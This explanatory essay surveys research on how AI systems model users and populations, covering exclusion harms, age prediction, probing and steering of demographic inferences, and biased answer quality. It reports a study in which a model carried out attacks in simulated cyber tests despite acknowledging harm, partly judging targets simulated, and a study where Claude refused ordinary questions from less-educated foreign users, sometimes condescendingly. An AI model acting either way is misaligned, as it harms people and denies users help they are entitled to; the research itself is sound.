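# How deployed AI systems represent users and populations, and the harms of being left out

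## Users, affected people, and what it means to represent them

An AI system that deals with people relies on some representation of them. A chatbot estimates what the person typing knows and wants. A lender's scoring program uses a statistical summary of past borrowers. These representations describe some people well and others badly, and leave some out entirely. Researchers in computer science, law and political philosophy study who is badly represented or left out, and how this harms them.

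Jonas Lerman's law-review essay *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013), an early statement of the problem, compares two invented people. One is a thirty-year-old professional in Manhattan. She carries a smartphone, pays by card, uses a dating website, posts location-tagged photographs and drives with a toll transponder, so companies and city agencies hold a record of nearly everything she does. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, which Lerman calls America's poorest city. He works part-time in a restaurant for cash, owns no phone, computer or car, and goes online only at the public library.

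Legal writing on big data at the time focused mostly on the woman's privacy, while Lerman worried about the man being overlooked. He argued that this is a separate danger from being watched, and that privacy law does little about it. If retailers use purchase records to choose sites, no shop opens near the man in Camden, and he misses out on both its goods and its jobs. If governments plan services from the data they already hold, the services go elsewhere. Lerman called the result "a new kind of voicelessness".

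His argument is statistical at its core. Leaving out the poor creates a systematic error because the missing people resemble one another, so collecting ten times as many records from Manhattan does not make an estimate for Camden more accurate. Enthusiasts for big data had accepted messy records because they expected errors in a very large dataset to be random and to cancel out.

Lerman did not expect American equality law to help. The poor are not a protected class under it, and a rule of strictly equal collection would force data collectors to establish each person's race and class before recording anything else, which he thought a double intrusion. He proposed a new principle, "data antisubordination", which he summed up as "a right not to be forgotten". At a minimum, it would guarantee that people who leave little data are not treated worse when the state distributes public goods. An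 agency using big data to plan job training or school funding might have to consider, and perhaps offset, the effect on people missing from its records. Courts could review whether those people had any voice in the process. Lerman wanted the principle to apply to private companies too.

The essay predicts harms but does not measure them. It relies on a 2013 estimate that 39 percent of the world's population used the internet, and Lerman expected the gap in access to narrow. His remedy has held up better than that estimate. It puts the duty on whoever makes the decision and does not require anyone to gather more information about the man in Camden. This matters because being recorded carries its own risks.

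### Users, populations and affected non-users

"The people a system represents" can mean three things, one of which is its users. A user model is the information a system holds about the person using it. A credit-scoring model represents a person only as a borrower, but the user model in a current chatbot can be broader. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, note that these systems infer a user's demographic traits, goals and moral commitments, and may treat the same person as a patient in one exchange and a tenant in the next.

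A population model represents a whole group, based on training data, surveys or people's ratings of a system's answers. It can be accurate even when the user model is wrong. For example, a chatbot might correctly summarise how nurses as a group feel about night shifts but misjudge the nurse it is talking to.

Affected non-users are people whom a system's output or action reaches although they neither operate nor instruct it. Designers have long called them indirect stakeholders. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) takes the term from value-sensitive design, a method that builds ethical considerations into technical work, and asks whether a system open to the public makes everyone a stakeholder. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring unfairness, gives the example of people whose honest transactions a fraud detector might flag. In medicine,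 *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts patients, families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators as stakeholders, and acknowledges that no formula settles whom to put first.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system, such as someone who didn't know they were the subject of a fake video. An earlier analysis, which used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Generative tools are well suited to impersonation, which probably explains part of the difference. Reporting may also contribute, because, as Li and colleagues warn, sensational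 cases such as deepfakes may be more likely to reach the databases than dull ones.

### Where the picture sits

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting numbers until the program's outputs fit examples, so nobody writes a description of people for the program to follow. The program's representation of people forms in three places.

Representation starts with the training data, the examples from which a model learns, such as texts, images or records. Groups that left few records are represented weakly or not at all in the population model.

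The objective is what the training process rewards. Training usually works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. Developers commonly average the loss over all the examples, so mistakes about a small group barely change it. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In both cases somebody chose the target, which may only be a proxy for what matters. For example, Fairlearn lists the cost of a patient's care as a common measure of how much the patient benefits, although the two can easily diverge.

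The third place is the running system. A chatbot's representation of its current user exists partly in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a particular input. It may also exist in stored memory, the notes that some products keep between conversations.

Developers check the finished system against a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A group left out of the benchmark can fare badly without changing the score.

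*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces problems through a system's life from data collection to deployment, partly so that regulators and affected populations know where to look for them. The right fix depends on where the problem arises. Suppose a surveyor recorded the man in Camden perfectly, so that he was no longer missing from the data. A retailer that ranks sites by expected revenue would then know exactly how little he spends and would still build elsewhere, because better data would not change its objective.

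### Five ways of being left out

Exclusion, then, covers more than missing data. It takes five forms.

A person or group is *absent* when the system's picture does not include them. Fairlearn's example is a search engine that answers a question about historical sites near St. Louis without mentioning Cahokia, the Native American city whose mounds still stand there.

A system *misreads* a person when it represents them inaccurately. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, includes the example of image software that assigns a non-binary person the wrong gender.

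A person is *outvoted* when a system records their view correctly but loses it in combining it with everyone else's. If 70 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers, a chatbot that learns a single style from them will be blunt with the other 30 too.

People are *stereotyped* when a fixed idea about their group replaces what is true of them. Shelby and colleagues mention an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.

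The last form is to be *disregarded*, meaning the system pursues its goal without giving the person any weight. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, frequently carried out attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests, even in cases where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so misreading played some part.

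Advertising gives a clearer example of a system that models people accurately but gives their welfare no weight in its objective. The Reuters articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* draw on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to those documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to each user's interests. A more accurate forecast of these users' clicks would bring them more scams, even though nobody has an interest in being cheated. Protecting them requires a different objective or a rule added to the matching system. Meta does apply some such rules. It bans advertisers when its software is at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and it charges likely scammers below that threshold higher rates. Its spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view and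 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in eighteen months.

Accuracy can also be an inadequate standard for representing whole groups. Engelmann and Susser recall Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce of the time but still helped entrench an old hierarchy. They add that many groups have no settled boundary or single self-image to check a portrayal against, and that members disagree about who may judge it. They would instead ask whether a portrayal lowers people's standing, a test based on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's principle that social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. Engelmann and Susser accept that no instrument can measure this and say that the public has to debate such judgments.

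### Three kinds of harm

The five forms describe how a person is left out of what a system represents or the purposes it serves. A separate vocabulary describes what happens to them as a result. It dates from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, which Crawford lists under a conference of SIGCIS, a society for the history of computing. That December, Crawford presented it to a much larger audience of machine-learning researchers in a keynote that Gizmodo reported.

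An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a good such as a loan, a job or medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists, a definition that *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) adopts. Shelby and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up a higher share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Such an advertisement can do harm even if nobody loses a job because of it. Later writers added quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for one group than for another.

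These types of harm can overlap. If voice recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of an under-represented language, Fairlearn's definition makes this a quality-of-service harm, even if nobody is refused anything. Engelmann and Susser treat it as a possible representational harm, because it can keep people from taking part as equals, and add that it may also restrict access to valuable technology. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) reports that writers on generative systems often treat quality of service as part of representational harm. If the voice system answers the phone at a benefits office, the same error also costs the caller money. Classifying the harm therefore requires knowing what the speaker was trying to do, not just the error rate. Such overlap is normal. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80 percent of the works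 they reviewed.

The labels still earn their keep, because they call for different tests. For allocation, Fairlearn suggests demographic parity, which holds when the rate of favourable decisions is the same in every group:

$$E[h(X)\mid A=a]=E[h(X)] \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Here $h(X)$ is the system's decision about a person with features $X$, counted as 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and $A$ is the person's group. A lender that approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another misses parity by 0.15. For quality of service, Fairlearn suggests bounded group loss, which caps the average loss within each group so that good results for the majority cannot offset bad ones for a minority. Both tests require a record of each person's group.

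Representational harm has no comparably simple measure. Researchers can count how often a system pairs women with "nurse", but the count does not show whether the pairing demeans anyone. Fairlearn acknowledges that its software works best for harms of allocation and quality of service because those are the easiest to measure. Engelmann and Susser think this difficulty helps explain why representational harm long received less study, and they consider the neglect harder to defend now that the most widely discussed systems constantly produce language and images about people.

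## How a chatbot forms a picture of its user

A consumer chatbot can hold information about its user in three places. The first is the model's activations, which change with every message and which users never see. The second is stored memory. The third is a separate classifier, a program that sorts accounts into categories such as "under 18" and turns features on or off accordingly.

Memory reaches the model as text. When someone opens a new chat, the software can place its notes about them in the instructions that the model processes before the first message. The notes then affect the model's activations much as typed words would. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15 percent of its users by June 2024. In 2025 ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, extended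 this memory to draw automatically on all of a person's past conversations. A classifier can use quite different evidence, such as the hours when someone is active, so different parts of the system can represent the same person differently.

### Age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a classifier that predicts users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists its signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use, and the age the user gave. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override a date of birth and can change later. OpenAI said in January that when someone's age is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience. Since August, that experience has been ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*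 (2026) describes as a version with study tools, parental controls and tighter limits on sensitive content.

An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can stay in the teen version or prove their age through a link in the account settings to Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, after which OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. OpenAI states that adults moved into the teen version by a new prediction can verify at any time, but it cautions on the same page that verification isn't available to every account.

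Adults lose more when Anthropic's system mistakes them for minors. Its chatbot, Claude, is for adults only, and according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. It restores them if the owner passes a check by another outside company, Yoti. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) described failing that check repeatedly because it never recognised the poster's face. The link was due to expire after 28 days, and the poster would then lose access to all the account's chats and memory. A single post doesn't show how often this happens.

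Neither of OpenAI's pages on age prediction gives an error rate. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, reported that the system misclassified roughly 12 percent of minors as adults. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million teenagers. There is no comparable figure for adults misclassified as minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode. Treating uncertain cases as minors will tend to reduce the first error but increase the second.

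For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers at a US children's media nonprofit registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The stated age affected the chatbot's reply but did not change the setting that controls the teen protections.

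Chatbots estimate a user's age much more accurately from an explicit statement than from hints. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. When the simulated user explicitly indicated an age, the chatbots estimated it with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. When the user gave only implicit cues, accuracy started at 19 percent and rose to 42 percent as the chat went on.

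### How a linear probe works

The numbers in a model's activations are unlabeled, so researchers can't tell just by looking at them what the model represents about its user. Instead, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a trait from the activations.

Yida Chen and colleagues brought this technique to chatbot users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their prototype, TalkTuner, showed people the model's apparent estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status while they chatted, and let them change it. Chen's team trained the probes behind it on conversations written by a language model instructed to reflect particular kinds of user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) that these simulated users mostly revealed their traits through the model's own stereotypes,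 so nobody could separate the effect of a trait from that of a stereotype.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got round this by making their simulated users state their traits outright. They studied four models with openly available weights: Magistral (French), Qwen3 (Chinese), and GPT-OSS and OLMo2 (American). Their procedure went as follows:

1. They wrote 2,500 dialogues in which a user gave a gender (male or female), a race (Black or white) and a class (rich or poor). Each also mentioned somebody with different traits, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probe had to learn whose traits were whose. Another 500 prompts disclosed nothing.
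2. They ran every dialogue through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, a word or piece of a word. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and they made a separate recording at each one. In GPT-OSS a recording contains 2,880 numbers.
3. For each trait and layer they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
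4. They tested the probes on dialogues that they had kept out of the training, and chose the layer where the probes did best. In Magistral this was layer 20 of 40.
5. They then applied the finished probes to new messages in which the user gave only a name, a job or a preference.

The calculation in the third step, for gender, is

$$P(\text{woman}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. The weights pick out one direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a message's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe answers "woman". The method is deliberately crude. A more powerful classifier might work out a user's gender by itself from raw traces of the text, whereas a weighted sum can succeed only if the model has already put the information into an easily readable form.

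Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored the probes by AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(\text{woman})>s(\text{man})\big)$$

Suppose a probe gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three men scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Giving everyone the same answer does not raise a probe's AUC, even if that answer is correct for most people.

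The probes scored above 0.98 on all three traits in the three larger models, and above 0.92 in OLMo2, the smallest. These scores are less impressive because the users had just stated their traits, but they do show that the models keep the user's traits separate from the neighbour's.

### Names, jobs and sports

The more revealing results come from messages in which users did not state the trait being measured. When users gave only a name, Magistral's probes matched the gender that US census records associate with the first name (AUC 0.989) and the race they associate with the surname (0.984). When users mentioned only a job, the "woman" scores rose and fell with the actual share of women in that occupation. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The class score correlated less strongly with real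 wages, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS and about 0.4 for the other two.

OLMo2's developers publish its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the origin of these associations. They counted how often the texts showed women or men doing each job, and the counts correlated at 0.80 with the gender the probe read from the model. The user model therefore seems to start from the population model. The French and Chinese models held American associations too, which the researchers think may come from shared English-language training texts.

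A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the models used what the probes found, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered them by adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. They asked the model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they steered more strongly along the race direction, the answers shifted from one country to the other. Steering along the gender direction changed the first name that the model guessed. Because these questions were about the user's identity, the test does not show how much the same directions affect answers to other requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

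They also examined career advice. When requests began "as a man" or "as a woman", OpenAI's GPT-5 refused more than 98 percent of them and asked for more context. They then removed the gender from the question and added the user's sport to the instructions, in a note styled like ChatGPT's memory. This time GPT-5 chose between the two jobs offered. With a sport associated with men, it picked the stereotypically male job 82.7 percent of the time. The paper's text gives the corresponding share of male jobs for sports associated with women as 62.5 percent, but its chart caption suggests that 62.5 percent of those answers were stereotypically female. On either reading, the sport changed the share of stereotypically male jobs by at least 20 percentage points.

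This does not prove that GPT-5 inferred a user's gender and then acted on it. The researchers could not probe the model because its weights are not public, and it might have linked a sport directly to a job without guessing anything about the user. Their test of GPT-OSS with names is stronger evidence of such an inference, because a first name has little to do with exercise except through gender. When the memory note contained only a first name, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

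### When a stereotype overrides a statement

Implicit personalization means adapting an answer to traits that a model has inferred and the user never mentioned. In their 2025 experiments, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether this stops once users say who they are, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. A simulated user either gave a neutral introduction or stated an age, gender, race or class, then spent six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These were neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, and fitted a stereotype in others.

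When users had stated nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics had a large effect on some models. The probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 7.4 percent of conversations with neutral content and 98.8 percent of those with stereotypically Asian content. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the share rose from zero to 24.6 percent.

Stating an identity helped, but did not always override stereotypes. When users stated one gender and then discussed topics associated with another, Llama's probe assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma did worse. For non-binary users and white users, among others, its probe ended up favouring the stereotyped group over the stated one. Gemma may therefore misread a man who says he is a man and then asks about clothing design.

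A user would not learn what a chatbot has assumed about him by asking it directly. When simulated users who had disclosed nothing asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. When one of these users asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

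Probe readings from late in a conversation may be partly an artefact of the method. The team trained the probes on short introductions but then used them deep into conversations. The probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even when the topics were neutral and the user had given no age.

### What happens in real conversations

The studies described so far used invented users. Kearney and colleagues (2025) instead took conversations that real people had with chatbots, added a question about salary, medicine, law, politics or state benefits at the end, and compared the answers across groups. They found that non-white users received lower salary recommendations and older users received more conservative political answers, even though the conversations contained no explicit demographic information. They reported the size of the difference only for salaries, and gave only the direction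 for the other topics.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, rebuilt the test to measure the size of the effect. They used three open models and about 34,500 English conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their own demographics. They recorded each model's answer, whereas Kearney's team had used the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no". A small change in probability often leaves the answer unchanged, so a real difference in the probabilities can nearly vanish in the answers.

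The group differences were often statistically significant but small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. For yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed. Individual conversations had a much larger effect and could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

That last figure is an extreme and the $360 is an average, so comparing them exaggerates the difference. Comparing pairs of users is fairer. In one of the two collections, Gemma's salary recommendations for two people who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average if they were in the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they weren't. For people who had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681, respectively. Changing the topic therefore added about $180 to the average difference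 and changing the group added between $3 and $14, while most of the variation came from neither.

Topic was a better predictor in the other collection, which had finer categories. A statistical model using topics, style and demographics accounted for 78 percent of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations there, and topics were the strongest predictors. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talking about budgets or job hunting lowered it. These effects are unlikely to reflect differences between the people who choose each topic, because the collection's organisers assigned most of the opening prompts at random.

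In ordinary life, people choose their own topics, and their choices differ by group. Younger participants talked more about looking for work, which helps explain the slightly lower salaries recommended to them. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore describe topic as a proxy for demographics. The proxy is partial, since taking topic into account typically reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 14 percent. Some links have no obvious explanation. For example, people who had chatted about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

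The team also tested whether a stronger model could infer the users' traits. They gave about 7,500 of the conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and asked it to pick a category for each of seven traits. They compared its score with that of a rule that always picks the most common category. Both scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
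|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the rule only on gender and English proficiency. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so these scores may understate what Kimi can do. It named "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, so it misread women, older people and second-language speakers more than others. Linear probes on two smaller models did somewhat better than guessing, but much worse than they had on invented dialogues.

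### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the cues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave the models a name, a job or an outright statement, and the 2025 experiments gave them six stereotypes in a row. In ordinary conversations, people seldom mention their demographics and usually say things that many kinds of people might say. English proficiency, which shows in the writing itself, was among the traits Kimi identified best. Dialect can be a strong cue for the same reason.

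The studies also tested different things. A probe tests whether information is present in the activations, and steering tests whether changing that information can change an answer. Neither shows that a model relies on the information when it recommends a salary. A model can also give different groups different advice without representing the groups, if it responds to job hunting and one group hunts for jobs more often. The user sees the same advice either way, but the remedies differ, because deleting a gender signal would do little about a difference caused by topic.

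The reassuring result from real conversations is also limited, because each test used a single conversation. A product with memory can collect a name from one chat, a job from another and a child's school from a third. The rise from 19 to 42 percent in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* suggests that hints accumulate. Over months, an ordinary user may reveal as much as the simulated users who state everything in one sentence.

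### Changing the internal signal

A developer might correct a chatbot's misreading of its user in the model's activations, if the misreading is represented there. In 2025 Neplenbroek and colleagues took the probe's weights for the identity the user had stated, multiplied them by a chosen factor, and added them to the activations. By the end of a conversation full of stereotypes that conflicted with that identity, the model rated the stated group as the most likely in more than 77 percent of cases, and for many groups it did so in every case. When the factor was too large, the model answered with only the group's name.

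The same technique mostly failed for people who had disclosed nothing. When the researchers steered the model towards "no information" to get a neutral picture, its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is probably the more common case, since few people start a chat by stating their race.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that followed the same outline, except that only one contained cues about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. They then asked for five film recommendations. Subtracting the model's activations for one conversation from those for the other isolated the effect of the cues. In the best case, the size of this difference had a correlation of 0.87 with how much the recommendations changed. Cues associated with Black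 users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users changed them in none. One explanation is that the models' neutral recommendations already suit a user they take to be white. This would fit a finding by Tonneau and colleagues (2026), cited in the study of real conversations, that Llama mostly guesses "white" unless the user says otherwise.

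To remove a cue's influence, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences into a single direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the component exactly, and larger values reverse its direction. Setting $\alpha=5$ moved one model's recommendations up to nine times as far from the stereotyped list as an instruction to ignore demographics did. The instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. General ability was mostly preserved, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by at most 2.8 points.

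A strong edit to a model can change its recommendations without removing the stereotype. The number of films that matched a stereotype fell significantly in seven of 18 settings, and the user's other cued trait kept its full influence in only three of those seven. In the most selective case, deleting the gender direction from a Mistral model cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points, or a little under one film in a list of five, and left race-related ones almost unchanged. In Qwen3, however, removing race reduced age-related content nearly as much as race-related content.

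The technique has other limits. The experiments that removed a signal tested only film recommendations, on three fairly small models. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their cues carry topics as well as demographic associations, so they cannot tell which they removed. They also did not check whether a new probe could still recover the trait after the removal. Some inferences are also worth keeping, because a model that stops responding to signs that its user is a child may also stop choosing films suitable for children.

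## Whether some users get worse answers because of who they seem to be

A chatbot may form different user models of two people who ask it the same question. Researchers have tested whether one of them then gets a less accurate, less safe or more condescending answer because of the group they seem to belong to. Lower accuracy or safety would be a quality-of-service harm, and condescension would be a representational harm.

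Some differences in the answers users get are welcome. A beginner may want a plainer explanation of inflation than an economist does, and OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes tailoring answers to users' preferences as desirable, provided it doesn't introduce harmful bias. Welcome and harmful differences are easiest to tell apart when a question has one correct answer, because a wrong answer helps neither the beginner nor the economist, however plainly it is explained.

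### Biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They placed a short biography of the person asking before each question and compared the results with the models' answers to the questions alone.

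On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users whose biographies presented them as less educated or as non-native English speakers. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The biographies include Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and Jimmy, a Texan who fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". Anika Patel has a doctorate in astrophysics but imperfect English. Alexei, who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", comes from a Russian village and had little schooling.

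The team also wrote biographies of people from the United States, Iran and China. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly for users with little education, averaged over a male and a female version of each biography.

| Model | No biography | United States | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
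| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by two or three points whatever the user's country, and Llama's fell by 13 to 15. Only Claude's accuracy depended heavily on nationality. Most of that gap disappeared when the users were doctoral students. Claude was then as accurate for Chinese users as it was with no biography, and lost an average of 3.5 points for Iranian users.

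Claude also refused some users more often. It declined 3.6 percent of questions that came without a biography and 3 percent of those from less educated Americans, but 10.9 percent of those from less educated foreigners. The other two models refused the last group less than 2 percent of the time. Claude would not tell a less educated Russian user that nuclear bombs release much of their energy as heat, and it suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It answered the same question correctly when there was no biography.

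Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. Since Claude refused at most about 11 percent of these less educated users' questions, condescending refusals made up less than 5 percent of its answers to them.

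Some of these replies look like role-play. When asked about investing, Claude announced that it was speaking in broken English and described how people handle money "in my village". It had apparently treated the user's biography as a part to play. The user gets a mocking non-answer whether the cause is a misunderstood prompt or a learned prejudice, but a developer would correct the two differently.

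The biographies are the weakest part of the experiment. A language model wrote many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature. Llama's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording. With biographies adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students, it got 89 to 90 percent of the SciQ questions right for educated Americans. With a different biography of an educated American, written for a separate comparison, it got only 67 percent, compared with 74 percent for a less educated American described in very similar language. Some of the apparent differences between groups may therefore come from the particular biographies used.

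The result for Claude is harder to attribute to incidental differences between the biographies, because in that separate comparison the pairs had the same hobbies and similar wording. Claude answered 94.8 percent of questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3 percent for a less educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison.

The AAAI conference published the paper in March 2026, but all three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how often current chatbots do the same.

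### Real requests under different names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) tested a much fainter cue, the user's stored name. Working at OpenAI, they had the company's models answer the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations again, changing only that name. By "first-person fairness" they mean fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone a system ranks, such as a loan applicant.

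Eloundou and colleagues describe an argument that a name should affect only how the chatbot addresses the user, since nobody can reliably infer demographics from it. They also describe the opposing argument, that guessing from a name might on average give users more of what they want. They therefore did not treat every difference in answers as a fault, and focused on lower quality and harmful stereotypes.

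To measure stereotypes, the team generated one answer for a name from each of two groups and asked GPT-4o to judge the pair. When they told GPT-4o which group had received which answer, it called almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid that information. For a request $x$, the harmful-stereotype score is

$$h(x)=P(\text{the pair fits a harmful stereotype})-P(\text{the pair reverses it})$$

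The overall score is the average of $h(x)$ over many requests.

Their main example is a user who asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Ashley, ChatGPT suggested education projects 48 percent of the time and engineering projects 52 percent. For Anthony, it suggested education projects 5 percent of the time and engineering projects 95 percent. Suppose the judge counts education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony as a harmful stereotype. The chance of drawing that pair is 0.48 × 0.95, or 0.456, and the chance of the reverse is 0.52 × 0.05, or 0.026. The score is the difference, 0.43, which is also the difference between the two names' chances of getting education projects.

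The subtraction removes coincidences. If both names got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped by chance, but another quarter would look reversed, so the score would be zero. Such effects can also be fragile. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in this example, both names got education projects 5 percent of the time.

Across all requests, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about 0.1 percent. Story-writing requests produced the most, with a score above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. GPT-4o rated the accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 requests. The ratings differed by less than 0.1 percent between genders and at most 0.15 percent between races, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

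Post-training, the later stage of training that includes learning from human feedback, helped reduce stereotyping. The team compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the main method used at this stage. On average, the final models' stereotype scores were about a fifth of what they had been before. Before this training, GPT-4o mini's answer to a user named Melissa treated "44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants, while its answer to a user named Anthony related it to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both users got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

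OpenAI was studying its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same private chats. The team did compare GPT-4o's judgments with those of paid human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, so the low score for gender is better supported than the low scores for race.

### How both results can be right

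A first name suggests a gender and perhaps a race, but not that someone left school early or struggles with English, the traits behind the largest drops in the biography experiment. Alexei's biography includes both traits and repeats them in nearly every sentence. Weak cues also produced only small differences between groups in the real conversations described earlier.

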